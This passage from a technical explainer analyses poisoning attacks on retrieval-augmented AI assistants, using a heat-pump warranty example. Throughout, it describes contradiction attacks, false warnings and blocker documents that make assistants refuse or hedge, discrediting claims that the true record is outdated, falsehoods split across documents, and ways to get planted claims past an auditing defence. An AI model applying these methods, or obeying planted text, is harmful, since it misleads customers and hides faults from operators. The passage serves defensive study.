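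An answer can name the notice it relies on and its effective date so that a customer can look it up, but a false notice can include both details, as the fabricated building amendments did. An assistant with access only to the knowledge base can't verify that the servicing condition is real, because that requires asking the person who approves the company's warranty terms or checking the approval records.

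## Contradictions that stop the system from answering

In a contradiction-based availability attack, the attacker wants the system to retrieve statements that can't all be true, so that the customer gets no usable answer. An invented servicing condition, by contrast, succeeds because no other document contradicts it.

Suppose an attacker has changed the warranty period to 12 months in the service manual and 36 months in the customer FAQ, while the warranty page still gives 24. A customer asks, "How long is the warranty on the heat pump?" Changing the number has little effect on a passage's embedding, so the retriever returns all three passages. The language model receives three different figures, and nothing in the text shows which is right. It can pick one, list all three, hedge ("The warranty period may vary") or decline to answer.

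When passages contradict each other, models seem to pick one claim more often than they decline to answer. In Ouyang and colleagues' tests, one outdated passage raised the share of wrong answers by 11 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model, but the share of uncertain answers by only about 1 to 7 points. Those passages had dates, so the choice was easier than it would be between three undated warranty pages. Still, an attacker who plants a plain contradiction may well cause wrong answers instead of stopping the system from answering.

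### Three rules for settling a conflict

An operator can give the system a rule instead of leaving the choice to the model. The table shows the results of applying three simple rules to the attack and to an honest conflict, in which the company extends the warranty from 24 to 36 months but updates only the warranty page.

| Rule | Attack: documents give 12, 24 and 36 | Honest conflict: one new page gives 36, two old ones give 24 |
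|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | No majority, so the system must refuse or break the tie | "24 months", which is out of date |
| Trust the newest | Whichever figure has the latest date | "36 months", which is correct |
| Refuse on conflict | No answer | No answer until the company updates the other pages |

A system that trusts the newest page always gives an answer, so an attack meant to stop it from answering can make it give a false answer instead. This rule is especially weak against in-place edits. If the system dates pages by when they were last modified, the attacker's edit makes the altered page the newest.

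The rules also differ in how many false pages an attacker must plant. Suppose the attacker can add pages but can't change or remove the three true ones, and the model reads every page. Under a majority vote, 24 months still has a majority after two false pages are added (3 of 5), but not after three (3 of 6). If the rule picks the most common figure, three false pages with three different figures change nothing, because 24 has three votes and each false figure has one. The attacker would need three pages that agree to force a tie, and a fourth to win. Under the refusal rule, a single page with any other figure stops the answer.

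### Conflicts without an attacker

No single rule suits every conflict, because documents disagree for different reasons. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected 458 questions with about nine Google search results each. Two annotators labelled how the results for each question related to one another, and a third reviewed the labels. The warranty examples in this table are invented.

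| Relation between the documents | Questions | Warranty example | Desired answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | Every page gives 24 months | State it plainly |
| Complementary information | 115 | 24 months for homes, 36 for businesses | Combine the two |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Engineers disagree on whether extended cover is worth buying | Summarise both sides |
| Outdated information | 62 | An old page gives 12 months, a newer one 24 | Give the current figure |
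| Misinformation | 5 | One page gives a false 12 months | Ignore the false page |

Refusal isn't the desired answer in any of these cases.

With an ordinary prompt, the models Cattan and colleagues tested gave the desired kind of answer to 59–68% of the questions. When the prompt included the type of conflict, they did so for 88–91%, an average gain of 24 points. Models that had to identify the type themselves before answering gained only 9 points on average, which is unsurprising because they identified it correctly for just 53–65% of questions.

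The 24-point gain is weaker evidence about poisoned facts than it seems. For Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode, naming the type raised the score on conflicting opinions from 36% to 88%, but on outdated and false information together only from 74% to 80%. A model that knows a source is wrong still has to work out which one. The dataset also has only five cases of misinformation, too few to show much about deliberate falsehoods.

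The models also hedged needlessly, so a vague reply is weak evidence of an attack. Among 40 unsatisfactory answers from the same model, those to questions with no conflict or with only outdated sources often expressed doubt or offered several possible answers.

An operator under attack can't supply the right label either. The figures 12, 24 and 36 could belong to three products or to three successive versions of the terms, or two of them could be false. Attackers can also manipulate software designed to resolve such conflicts. *PURPOSE* (2026) describes an attack on three of these methods, tested with five models including GPT-5.2. One of the methods, AstuteRAG, rejects documents that contradict the model's internal knowledge. Earlier attacks rarely succeeded against it more than 20% of the time, while the new attack succeeded 38% of the time on average.

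### Three routes to a missing answer

An attacker can also stop the system from answering without planting any conflicting facts.

| Route | What the planted text does | Depends on contradiction? | Depends on an instruction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual contradiction | Gives other values for the same fact | Yes | No |
| False warning | Declares the other evidence unreliable | Not between facts; the true documents may all agree | Not necessarily, but *SafeRAG*'s version includes one |
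| Blocker document | Draws a refusal to one particular question | No | In one of three versions |

The company can fix conflicting figures by correcting two of them. But if an attacker has added a false warning, the warranty page, manual and FAQ may all list "24 months", and someone who checks only those pages will find nothing wrong.

### Conflict and false warnings in SafeRAG

The *SafeRAG* benchmark covers contradictions and false warnings. Liang and colleagues used their 100 sets of questions and passages from Chinese news to test 14 components: four retrievers, two tools that filter or condense passages, and eight language models. By default, the system read two passages per question, one of which was the attack text.

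They scored the answers in two ways. For the accuracy score, a judge model read each answer and decided which of several prepared statements it supported or contradicted. The score, from 0 to 1, averages how well the answer identified the true statements and the false ones:

F1(avg) = [F1(correct) + F1(incorrect)] / 2

Each F1 combines the share of relevant statements the answer identified with how often it was right about them. The attack score measures how much of the attack's key wording appeared in the answer, meaning the false fact for conflicts and the refusal for warnings. Both scores agreed with human judgements in about 90% of cases or more.

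| Model | Conflict: attack score | False warning: attack score | False warning: accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 31% | 83% | 0.21 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | 83% | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 | 34% | 84% | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 72% | 0.32 |
| Qwen 7B | 25% | 43% | 0.26 |
| Qwen 14B | 35% | 71% | 0.18 |
| Baichuan 13B | 13% | 0% | 0.72 |
| ChatGLM 6B | 45% | 0% | 0.51 |

*SafeRAG* shows that conflicting passages can put false facts into answers, but its conflict column doesn't measure how often they stop a system from answering. In one test item, the true passage gave a 61% chance of a small interest-rate cut and the altered one gave 69%. An answer that repeated 69% raised the attack score, while a refusal or a vague answer did not.

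The false warnings often made six of the eight models refuse to answer. Liang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be more sensitive to such attacks. Stronger models may simply be better at following instructions, including planted ones. ChatGLM 6B fits this explanation, because it repeated more false facts than any other model in the conflict test but never produced the refusal. Baichuan 13B fits less well, because it resisted both attacks despite being almost as large as Qwen 14B. Because the warning combined a false claim with an order, the experiment can't show which one caused the refusals.

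Like soft ads, both kinds of attack text did less damage when the system had to retrieve them from the knowledge base than when the researchers gave them directly to the model.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. Mu and colleagues also list the benchmark's small sample and restriction to Chinese as limitations. More recent evidence on loss of service comes from tests of blocker documents and related attacks.

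### Blocker documents

*Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) introduced the blocker document, a single planted text that makes a system refuse to answer a particular question. The paper assumes an attacker who can add and edit one document and query the system, but can't change other documents and doesn't know which models the system uses.

A question counted as jammed if the system answered it before the attack, rightly or wrongly, but not afterwards. Excluding questions the system already failed to answer keeps its ordinary refusals from inflating the result. The tests used six open models and 100 questions from each of two standard collections.

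| Kind of blocker | Does it contain an instruction? | Questions jammed, by model and setting |
|---|---|---|
| A direct order to refuse | Yes | 5–90% |
| A text by another language model | Usually not | 1–53% |
| A word string from an automated search | No | 28–73% |

The texts written by another language model usually rely on a false claim. One stated that details of a film's shooting location were hard to find, and the system then failed to name the state where the crew had filmed. Classified by content, this text is misleading context. Because it gives no other location, it contradicts only the idea that the location is known, not the true passages about where the crew filmed.

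StruQ is a method for training models to ignore instructions inside documents. In a test with one version of Mistral 7B, it cut the success rate of direct orders from 55–70% to 20–25%, but the success rate of the word strings rose from 25–35% to 50–65%. This suggests that a system that ignores planted orders could still be stopped by other blockers. However, the test used only 20 questions, and StruQ did not weaken the orders on every model.

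The word strings were effective, but they worked much less well on other models or reworded questions. When Shafran and colleagues tried them on a different open model, they jammed at most 19% of questions, and on eight larger or commercial models at most 13%. Rewording the customer's question cut success to between 2% and 16%. In a small test, blockers built specifically for GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash jammed three, one and three questions out of ten, respectively. This shows that commercial models weren't immune, but ten questions are too few to establish a rate.

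Zhang and colleagues later reran all three kinds in a benchmark of 13 attacks. They found success rates of 35–100% on five standard question collections, but only 0–10% on expanded versions of two of them, which had many more correct passages. Much of that drop came from retrieval. On the expanded Natural Questions store, the score for how well the planted texts got into the search results fell from around 0.8 to between 0.06 and 0.25. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves once it has read a blocker alongside plenty of correct text.

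A customer who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studies "soft failures", fluent answers that discuss the topic but avoid a conclusion by citing invented conflicts or ambiguity. An assistant asked about the warranty might explain what warranties usually cover and mention that sources differ, but never say how long this one lasts. A single planted document can cause this failure even when all the others agree, because it only has to suggest a dispute.

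Across three question collections and three small open models, their attack produced soft failures for 80–98% of questions and refusals for at most 14%. When the number of passages in the prompt rose from four to ten, the soft-failure rate on Natural Questions rose for all three models, from 86–97% to 92–99%. In contrast, the success rate of Shafran and colleagues' word strings against Vicuna 7B fell from 72% with three passages to 26% with ten. The three open models are old too, and the clean system could answer all the questions substantively.

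### Whether the system should refuse

The case for refusing is easy to see with a stair width. A designer who gets no answer can open the regulations, while one who gets a wrong answer may build the stairs. For the heat pump, the choice depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong:

refuse if p × cost of a wrong answer > cost of a refusal

Let p be the probability that the system would pick a false value. In the earlier example, 5% of pumps broke down in their second year and each repair cost £400, so telling an owner "12 months" cost £20 on average. If an owner who gets no answer phones the company, and the call costs £5 in staff time, refusing is cheaper whenever p exceeds 25%. When the assistant would choose at random between 12, 24 and 36 months, p is two in three, so it should refuse, provided the two wrong figures cost about the same. If three current pages agree and one old page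 differs, p may be well below 25%, which would make answering cheaper.

But this calculation assumes that conflicts are accidental. An attacker can create them on purpose, and a strict refusal rule makes that easy. If 1,000 owners ask about the warranty each year, one inserted page could cost the company £5,000 in phone calls. Without the rule, the three true pages might have outweighed the false one, and the system would have answered correctly.

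Training models to be cautious may have a similar drawback. Shafran and colleagues compared three models of about seven billion parameters and found that Llama 2, which ranked as the most trustworthy on one safety benchmark, was also the easiest to jam. They suggest that blockers exploit a model's reluctance to give unsafe answers. Three models are too few to establish a general pattern, and the models ranked differently on other safety benchmarks.

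Phoning the company also helps only if it will supply the information the assistant withheld. Shafran and colleagues give the example of a business owner who wants to keep bad reviews out of AI-generated summaries. If customers ask how reliable the heat pump is and the assistant declines to answer, the seller has no reason to read them the complaints. The refusal alone harms customers, without anyone telling them anything false about the pump.

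A middle course is for the assistant to report each figure with its source: "The warranty page gives 24 months, the manual 12 and the FAQ 36. Please confirm the period with the manufacturer." The customer still doesn't know the warranty period, but knows not to rely on any one figure, and the company knows which pages to inspect. This is much more useful than a soft failure, which mentions a disagreement without identifying the sources or the point in dispute. Cattan and colleagues would mark this reply down if two of the figures were misinformation, because they want the model to ignore false sources. That standard is reasonable when a model can identify the false sources, but here it cannot.

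### Why the attack looks like poor quality

"I don't have enough information" is harder to recognize as the result of an attack than a false warranty period, because it contains no claim to check against the official terms. RAG systems also often return it when there is no attack. The knowledge base may lack the document, the retriever may miss it, or a safety filter may misfire. In one of Shafran and colleagues' tests, with no attacker involved, Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to say where *Sex and the City* takes place because the question triggered a filter for sexual content.

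Jammed answers can look just like these failures. When a blocker stopped Llama 2 from answering how many seasons a television series had, the model generated a long, apologetic explanation that its documents covered the show's production but not the number of seasons. This reply was closer in embedding similarity to the correct answer (0.78) than to the refusal the attacker had aimed for (0.34).

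Soft failures are even harder to count. Two standard classifiers, one for refusals and one for successful attempts to bypass a model's safety rules, detected almost none of the cases from Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues. The researchers expect users to blame such answers on gaps in the documents. This is plausible, but their experiments measured answers and not what users believed.

The problem can also be hard to see in the overall refusal rate. Suppose the assistant receives 1,000 questions a month and normally declines 10% of them. Chance would move the monthly total of 100 refusals up or down by about nine or ten. If a blocker stops the answer to a question that five customers ask, the total rises to about 105, and nobody will notice. If it stops answers about the length of the warranty, which 40% of customers ask about, refusals rise to about 460, and the company will look for a cause.

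The company would learn more from asking the same questions every month than from the total, because it could see which ones the assistant had stopped answering. It would still have to find out why, since a genuine update that left the old manual in place could have caused the same refusal.

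## False values combined with reasons to distrust the true one

When the warranty page, the manual and the FAQ give three different periods, the text gives the assistant no reason to choose one over the others. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer can supply a reason. For example, the attacker could add a page to the heat-pump company's knowledge base claiming that the warranty is 12 months and that any page giving 24 months is out of date.

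This page combines several types of corruption. The 12-month figure is a direct value change, and the remark about the other pages is misleading context. The three true pages still give 24 months, so the retrieved passages also contradict each other. Some systems respond to such a page by not answering, which isn't what the attacker wants. The false amendment notices in the building-regulation tests had the same structure.

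The remark about outdated pages (a "discrediting claim") helps the attacker only if the retriever also returns a page with the true warranty period. It adds nothing if an in-place edit has already removed the only true statement of that period.

### Why true pages stop counting as evidence

A small calculation shows what the discrediting claim changes. Suppose the warranty is either 12 or 24 months, both are equally likely at the outset, and each page independently has a 10% chance of giving the wrong figure. Three pages give 24 and one gives 12. The odds are then

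24 months : 12 months = (0.9³ × 0.1) : (0.1³ × 0.9) = 81 : 1

This result depends on the pages being independent. If the company had shortened the warranty and forgotten to update its old pages, all three would be wrong for the same reason. They would then count as one source, and the odds would be

24 months : 12 months = (0.9 × 0.1) : (0.1 × 0.9) = 1 : 1

The three true pages therefore no longer protect a reader who believes the discrediting claim, and a fourth wouldn't help. Language models don't calculate odds like this, but the example shows why the claim could also persuade a careful person.

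### One planted document and four system designs

In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) tested how much such a claim adds and whether the system's design affects the result. The experiment used 921 questions from Natural Questions and its full collection of Wikipedia passages, with one false document planted per question. Korn kept only questions for which the retriever ranked a passage with the correct answer in the top ten before the attack, so the false document usually had to compete with a true one.

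The same language model, GPT-5-mini, wrote the answers in all four designs:

- Standard RAG puts the ten retrieved passages into one prompt.
- Agentic RAG lets the model decide when to search, reword its query and search again.
- Multi-agent debate, in a design called MADAM-RAG, gives each of the ten passages to a separate copy of the model. The copies discuss their answers over several rounds, and another copy writes the final answer.
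- A recursive language model receives far more text, typically about 2,600 passages from the relevant Wikipedia articles. It writes code to search and compare them, and calls itself on selected parts.

Korn separately tested two kinds of planted document that gave the same wrong answer. One was a plain, encyclopedia-style passage. The other followed an earlier attack called CorruptRAG and claimed that sources with the correct answer were outdated. It also contained text that made it easier to retrieve.

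| Design | Clean accuracy | Success of plain falsehood | Success of plain falsehood when retrieved | Success with discrediting claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RAG | 92.0% | 30.7% | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agentic RAG | 92.4% | 9.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Recursive language model | 91.5% | 16.1% | 16.1% | 24.4% |
| Multi-agent debate | 56.6% | 28.0% | 44.7% | 45.5% |

The success rates cover only questions that the design answered correctly without an attack. The document with the discrediting claim reached the model almost every time, so a separate column for retrieved cases is unnecessary.

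Standard RAG and the recursive language model were equally accurate on the clean knowledge base, but attack success rates against them differed by nearly 58 percentage points. One question was which baseball shortstop had won the most Gold Glove awards. Standard RAG gave the wrong player and repeated the planted claim that newer data supported him. The agentic system gave the correct answer, Ozzie Smith, and noted that one document was wrong.

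When the agentic system did give a wrong answer, it repeated phrases such as "outdated" or "latest data" 63% of the time, compared with 34% for standard RAG. Korn suggests that repeated searching gives the model more chances to absorb the false claim. A simpler explanation is that the agentic system tends to describe its search in its answers, so it quotes its sources more often.

### Retrieval and wording

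The document with the discrediting claim had two advantages over the plain one: the retriever returned it more often, and its text was more persuasive. In three of the designs, the plain passage reached the model for only about 61.5% of questions. To separate the two advantages, Korn looked at the questions for which both documents reached the model:

wording effect = success with discrediting claim − success of plain falsehood, on those questions

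retrieval effect = total difference in success − wording effect

| Design | Total difference | Retrieval effect | Wording effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RAG | 50.2 points | 18.0 points | 32.2 points |
| Agentic RAG | 34.5 points | 4.3 points | 30.2 points |
| Recursive language model | 8.4 points | 0.2 points | 8.2 points |
| Multi-agent debate | 17.7 points | 19.5 points | −1.8 points |

The total differences cover all 921 questions, so they don't exactly match those in the first table. The recursive language model reads so many passages that they already included the plain document about 94.5% of the time, so better retrieval could add almost nothing. In the debate system, the wording effect could not be distinguished from chance (95% interval from −7.2 to 3.8 points).

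The 32-point wording effect for standard RAG reflects every difference between the two texts, not only the claim that other sources are outdated. The plain passage was 80 to 120 words long and full of invented detail, while the other was much shorter.

### Wrong answers and missing answers

The debate system's figures are the hardest to interpret, because it gave no definite answer to 41.4% of the questions even without an attack. For 29.6% it listed several possible answers without choosing one, and for 11.7% it produced no answer.

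Korn cautions that the low accuracy may be partly due to the reimplementation. The original system ran on local open models, while Korn's version called GPT-5-mini over the internet. The copies also read each other's full replies between rounds, although the original paper describes summaries. But *PURPOSE* also reports low accuracy in some cases for multi-agent debate, which it tested with five other models. Clean accuracy there ranged from 34% to 90%, depending on the model and question collection.

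The breakdown of answers also affects how to interpret the success rates. The next table shows this breakdown for all 921 questions when attacked with the document that contains the discrediting claim.

| Design | Correct | Wrong | No definite answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RAG | 16.5% | 72.6% | 11.0% |
| Agentic RAG | 51.5% | 29.3% | 19.2% |
| Recursive language model | 69.1% | 29.2% | 1.7% |
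| Multi-agent debate | 26.8% | 1.5% | 71.6% |

The attack succeeded on 51.9% of all questions, but the debate system committed to a wrong answer only 14 times. Nearly all of the successes must therefore be answers that listed the false value beside the true one, so an attack designed to produce wrong answers worked mainly as an availability attack. In one case, the system presented two origins of the name Marilyn as equally possible, although the copies of the model favoured the correct one by seven to one.

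Agentic RAG and the recursive language model, the two strongest designs, gave wrong answers equally often in the table. The recursive model did better because it gave more correct answers where the agentic system hedged. A customer who hears "12 or 24 months" at least knows to check, so the agentic system's failures would do less harm than its attack success rate suggests.

The judge model that assigned these categories was again GPT-5-mini. Its labels matched human labels on 86.5% of a sample of 384 answers, but only 48.5% of the answers it classed as correct and pointing out a problem with the sources belonged in that category. Korn therefore reduces the debate system's rate of detected conflicts from 21.6% to about 10–11%. The sample was too small to show whether the judge was equally accurate for all four designs, whose answers look quite different.

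### What the better designs may be doing

The recursive language model resisted the attack, possibly because it compares passages more carefully or because the planted document is only a tiny part of what it reads. Korn could not separate these explanations because about 90% of the larger text collections would not have fitted into GPT-5-mini's context window, the amount of text a model can read at once.

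An experiment in *DenialRAG* counts slightly against the second explanation. As the number of genuine passages beside the planted one increased from 0 to 19, the attack's success rate stayed between 83% and 90% with Llama 3.1 8B and rose from 87% to 93% with Mistral 7B. But 19 passages are far fewer than 2,600, and both models are much weaker than GPT-5-mini.

The recursive language model is more resistant, but it is also slower and more expensive. It took a median of 79.5 seconds per question, compared with 11.0 for agentic RAG and 6.4 for standard RAG. Korn roughly estimates that it costs about 6 cents per question, while agentic RAG costs about a tenth of a cent. A company could reasonably choose agentic RAG for a support assistant, where customers expect a quick answer.

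The attack succeeded against all four designs on 119 questions and against none of them on 114. The correct answers had a median length of 15 characters in the first group and 56 in the second. Korn suggests that short answers are easier to replace with something plausible, which would apply to "24 months".

### Different reasons to distrust the true value

Researchers have paired false values with several kinds of supporting claim, which give different reasons to distrust the true record. In CorruptRAG, the claim is that the true record is outdated. According to Korn, the CorruptRAG paper reported success rates of 95% and 97% for two versions of the attack on Natural Questions, but tested only standard RAG.

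Chang, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced AuthChain in *One Shot Dominance*. This attack focuses on making the false value look well supported. The planted document links several pieces of evidence and cites invented experts or institutions. For the heat pump, it might attribute the 12 months to a consumer agency. They tested AuthChain on six models and included questions that require combining several facts.

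The document in *DenialRAG* names the true value, dismisses it as a common misconception, and explains how the supposed mistake arose. The one in *PURPOSE* accepts that the true value used to be correct but invents a recent event that changed it. For example, it might report that the manufacturer revised its warranty terms last month. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) also invent events that overturn the accepted answer, and add the claim that several institutions now agree on the new one.

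*DenialRAG* provides the cleanest measurement of what denying the true value adds, because it removed the denial from its own planted passage and left the rest in place. The attack's average success rate across four models and three question collections fell from 75% to 58%. A version with a one-sentence denial and no explanation reached 71%, so most of the gain came from the denial rather than the explanation.

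*PURPOSE* made a similar comparison on Natural Questions with DeepSeek-V3.2. In standard RAG, a false value alone succeeded on 67% of questions and the full document on 82%. With AstuteRAG, which compares documents with the model's own knowledge, success rose much more, from 19% to 61%. But adding an invented event alone changed success by between −6 and +15 percentage points across four system designs. The rest of the gain came from making the event consistent with known facts and from how the document presented it.

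A claim that something has changed can work even when the fact could not have changed. In standard RAG on Natural Questions, the documents in *PURPOSE* succeeded for 84% of questions about changeable facts and 79% of questions about facts fixed by definition. The groups had only 18 and 43 questions, respectively, so the two rates may not really differ.

### Denials and updates on newer models

*DenialRAG* also compared its attack with reruns of earlier ones on eight models, with one planted document among the five retrieved. The table shows average success over three question collections.

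| Planted claim | Four cheaper models | Four frontier models | GPT-5.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| False value alone | 55% | 43% | 41% |
| False value backed by authorities (AuthChain) | 74% | 49% | 38% |
| True value is outdated (CorruptRAG) | 77% | 65% | 79% |
| True value is a misconception | 84% | 53% | 40% |

The denial raised the success rate by 29 points on the cheaper models but by only 10 on the frontier ones. The claim that the true value was outdated raised it by 22 points in both groups. On GPT-5.5, this claim nearly doubled the success rate, while the other two claims did not raise it.

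The paper's explanation is that stronger models check claims against what they learned in training. A denial contradicts their training data, but that data can't rule out that a fact has changed since training ended. This is plausible, though newer models were not always more resistant. The frontier group includes GPT-4o, from 2024, and all four claims in the table succeeded more often on GPT-5.2 than on GPT-4o.

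*PURPOSE* reran CorruptRAG and also found the update claim effective. In standard RAG with GPT-5.2, 90–91% of answers supported only the false value, compared with 30–56% when a single document merely asserted it. CorruptRAG also outperformed the newer attack in most tests of standard RAG. The newer attack did better mainly in systems built to resolve conflicts, though its advantage there depended on the model.

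### Where the success rates cannot be compared

Results for AuthChain vary so much between these papers that comparisons across them can be unreliable. On Natural Questions with standard RAG, Lu and colleagues found that its success rate was 36 to 51 percentage points higher than that of a false value alone. In *DenialRAG*, the difference ranged from −8 to +27 points, depending on the model. In *PURPOSE*, AuthChain did worse than the false value alone on all five models, by 9 to 24 points, partly because the retriever returned the AuthChain document for only 73% of questions, compared with 99% for the document with only the false value.

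Some of the differences between studies come from how they score attacks. *DenialRAG* uses the looser rule of Zou and colleagues, which counts any answer that contains the false value. Korn found the false value in about 92% of standard RAG's answers under attack but counted only 83% as successes. *PURPOSE* counts an answer as a success if it presents both values as plausible. For example, one system gave both the correct 1850 and the planted 1851 for the first cable under the English Channel.

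Each attack in *PURPOSE* also used its own false answers. Some falsehoods are easier to believe than others, so part of the difference between two attacks may come from their false answers.

The results from Lu and colleagues are the hardest to compare with the others. They report success on 86–91% of Natural Questions items with four small models, compared with 30–46% for a false value alone. But their knowledge base held only 115 to 127 genuine passages for Natural Questions, alongside 100 planted documents. Nearly half of the retrieved passages were planted, many presumably for other questions. The attacks may also have been tested on different questions, and each rate comes from a single run.

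In a later test in the same paper, with what appear to be the same settings, the attack succeeded on 71% of questions with Llama 3 8B, compared with 88% in the main table. This 17-point difference is much larger than the attack's lead of 5 to 9 points over its strongest rival on this collection.

### Does the reason matter more than the falsehood?

Korn concludes that wording, not retrieval, explains most of the discrediting document's advantage over the plain falsehood in three of the four designs. This does not show that the reason for distrust matters more than the false value, since the plain falsehood already did a lot of damage by itself.

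Across all questions for which the plain document reached the model, it succeeded 52% of the time in standard RAG, and the discrediting wording added 32 points. In the recursive language model, the plain document succeeded 19% of the time and the wording added 8 points. The plain document fooled the debate system, or at least made it hedge, 53% of the time, and the discrediting wording added nothing measurable. Agentic RAG was the only system in which the wording added more (30 points) than the plain document achieved alone (17%). A design that can search for more evidence seems to handle an ordinary conflict between documents well, but to be more easily misled when a document gives reasons to distrust the true value.

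These experiments used public facts, many of which the models had probably seen in training. Korn notes that GPT-5-mini may have recalled some of its correct answers under attack from training. For facts a model hasn't learned, such as one company's warranty terms, the result could change in either direction.

A plain "12 months" would probably succeed more often, leaving less for a discrediting claim to add. If the plain falsehood already succeeded for 90% of questions, the claim could add at most 10 percentage points. But the company's true pages would be the only evidence against the false figure, and the claim is meant to discredit those pages. The claim would probably matter most when the retriever returns several true pages, because they would outnumber a plain falsehood. With only one true page against one false page, the plain falsehood might succeed often enough without the claim.

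Newer models' resistance to denials seems to depend on remembering the true answer, so it probably wouldn't carry over to questions whose answers they don't remember. AstuteRAG has the same limitation, although *PURPOSE* reports that it cut CorruptRAG's success rate from 91% to 18% with GPT-5.2 on Natural Questions.

*PURPOSE* suggests that its attack may be less effective on specialised topics, because it relies on a public language model for background facts. That limitation would do little to protect the heat-pump company, since an attacker can read the warranty terms on its website and an employee with edit rights already knows them.

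A direct test would use invented products, plant each false value with and without a discrediting claim, and vary the number of true pages that reach the model. None of these studies ran such a test, so the size of the effect on private facts is unknown.

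## Corruption spread over several documents, and cases outside the laboratory

A single planted page can discredit the true ones, but an attacker who controls several documents may not need to, because false documents that agree with each other look like independent confirmation. The attacker can also split a falsehood across the documents or use each one to affect a different topic.

### How the true page becomes the minority

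Suppose someone changes the warranty period from 24 months to 12 in the service manual and the customer FAQ, but not on the warranty page. When a customer asks how long the warranty lasts, the retriever returns all three documents, and the correct page looks like the mistake because the other two both give 12 months.

A reader who treats the documents as independent should believe the false figure. With the 10% chance of error per page assumed earlier, the odds are

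12 months : 24 months = (0.9² × 0.1) : (0.1² × 0.9) = 9 : 1

A reader who knew that one person had edited both documents would count them as one source. But nothing in the text shows this, and a manual and an FAQ normally have different authors.

For false documents to outnumber three true ones, an attacker must edit two of the true documents or insert four new ones. Editing takes fewer documents because each edit also removes a true statement. With five true documents, the attacker must edit three or insert six. The false documents must all give the same figure to form a majority.

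An attacker can also split a falsehood so that no single document contains it. Suppose the manual states that pumps delivered since January 2026 come with Basic cover, and the FAQ states that Basic cover lasts 12 months. Neither sentence gives a false warranty period for the heat pump, but together they imply one. Splitting the falsehood makes the attack less reliable, because the retriever must return both documents. If it returned each for 80% of questions, independently of the other, it would return both for only 64%.

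Finally, an attacker could corrupt several topics in different ways. They might change the warranty period in one document, delete the surge-protector exception from another and add a made-up servicing condition to a third. Customers would report problems that seem unrelated, and correcting the warranty period would fix only one of them. Neither of the two multi-document studies described next tested such a mixture.

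### Weak support from five documents

In *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026) studied false documents that each weakly support the same wrong answer. They planted five short documents per question. By default, about a fifth of each document supported the false claim, and the rest was ordinary text on the topic.

The researchers took 100 pairs of similar questions from HotpotQA and MS MARCO and tested 108 configurations, which combined the two question collections with three retrievers, three values of k (2, 3 and 5), three arrangements of databases and two language models. They then used a regression analysis to estimate how much each setting changed the attack success rate on average. The table shows the five largest effects.

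| Change in the system | Change in attack success |
|---|---|
| Poisoning the second of two databases as well as the first | +11.0 points |
| Using gpt-oss-120b instead of Llama 4 Scout | +8.8 points |
| Adding a clean second database | −8.4 points |
| Retrieving five passages instead of two | +7.6 points |
| Using a graph-based retriever instead of BM25 | −6.4 points |

These figures show what made the attack more or less successful, but not how often it succeeded.

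In the experiment by Pereira and colleagues, going from one poisoned database to two raised attack success by only 2.6 points, although they conclude that poisoning several databases is the main driver of the attack. The second database was a copy of the first, so it added more true text but no new facts. Adding it clean lowered attack success by 8.4 points, and poisoning it then raised success by 11.0. The share of correct answers rose by 12.4 points and then fell by 11.6, so it also changed little overall. Attack success seems to depend on the ratio of false to true text, which stays about the same when both are copied.

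Retrieving more passages probably helps the attacker until the planted documents run out, and then it helps the true ones. This would explain why raising k had opposite effects in two studies. Pereira and colleagues never retrieved more than five passages, so every extra place could go to a planted document, and the attack succeeded more often as k rose. Zou and colleagues also planted five texts per question, but they raised k to 50, and success fell to 41%.

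The researchers also scored how openly each document supported the false claim. Most of the text in their documents scored as normal, while documents from a more direct attack scored as poisoned much more often. This difference is partly due to the scoring method, which gives the most points for stating the false claim outright, and the researchers' documents contained little such text. The scoring software must also be given both the false claim and the correct answer. An operator who knew both would already have found the problem, so the scores don't show what a practical check would catch.

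### When a defence relies on agreement

*Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that depends partly on agreement between documents. One language model reads the retrieved documents and lists their claims. A second, the auditor, looks for suspicious claims, and a third decides whether the remaining claims are sufficient. A fourth writes the answer from the approved claims without seeing the documents.

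The auditor's risk score is

risk = influence × (1 − support)

Influence measures how much the answer would change without the claim. Support is the share of other documents' claims about the same subject that agree with it. The auditor rejects claims with a risk above 0.65 and approves those at or below 0.45.

This works well against a single false document. Suppose the influence of every claim about the heat pump's warranty is 0.9, and the retriever returns the warranty page, the manual and the FAQ.

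| Documents altered to 12 months | Risk of "24 months" | Risk of "12 months" |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.45, approved | 0.9 × (1 − 0) = 0.90, rejected |
| Two of three | 0.9 × (1 − 0) = 0.90, rejected | 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.45, approved |

After the second edit, the auditor discards the true page and approves the false ones. The system would have been safer without this check, because the model would at least have received documents that disagreed.

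In the main test, with about 50 questions from each of five collections, the defended system endorsed the false claim for 2.1% of questions, compared with 27.5% for an undefended one. Yu and colleagues then tried three strategies aimed at the defence itself:

| Planted documents | Got past the auditor | Got through the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Support one another | 70.3% | 63.3% |
| Include contradictory evidence | 57.3% | 32.7% |
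| Make claims that resemble genuine ones | 31.5% | 16.7% |

It is less clear how many wrong answers the mutually supporting documents caused. The paper also gives attack success rates of 8% and 10% for these documents on two collections, but the researchers estimated the rates by scaling the audit results and did not judge the answers directly.

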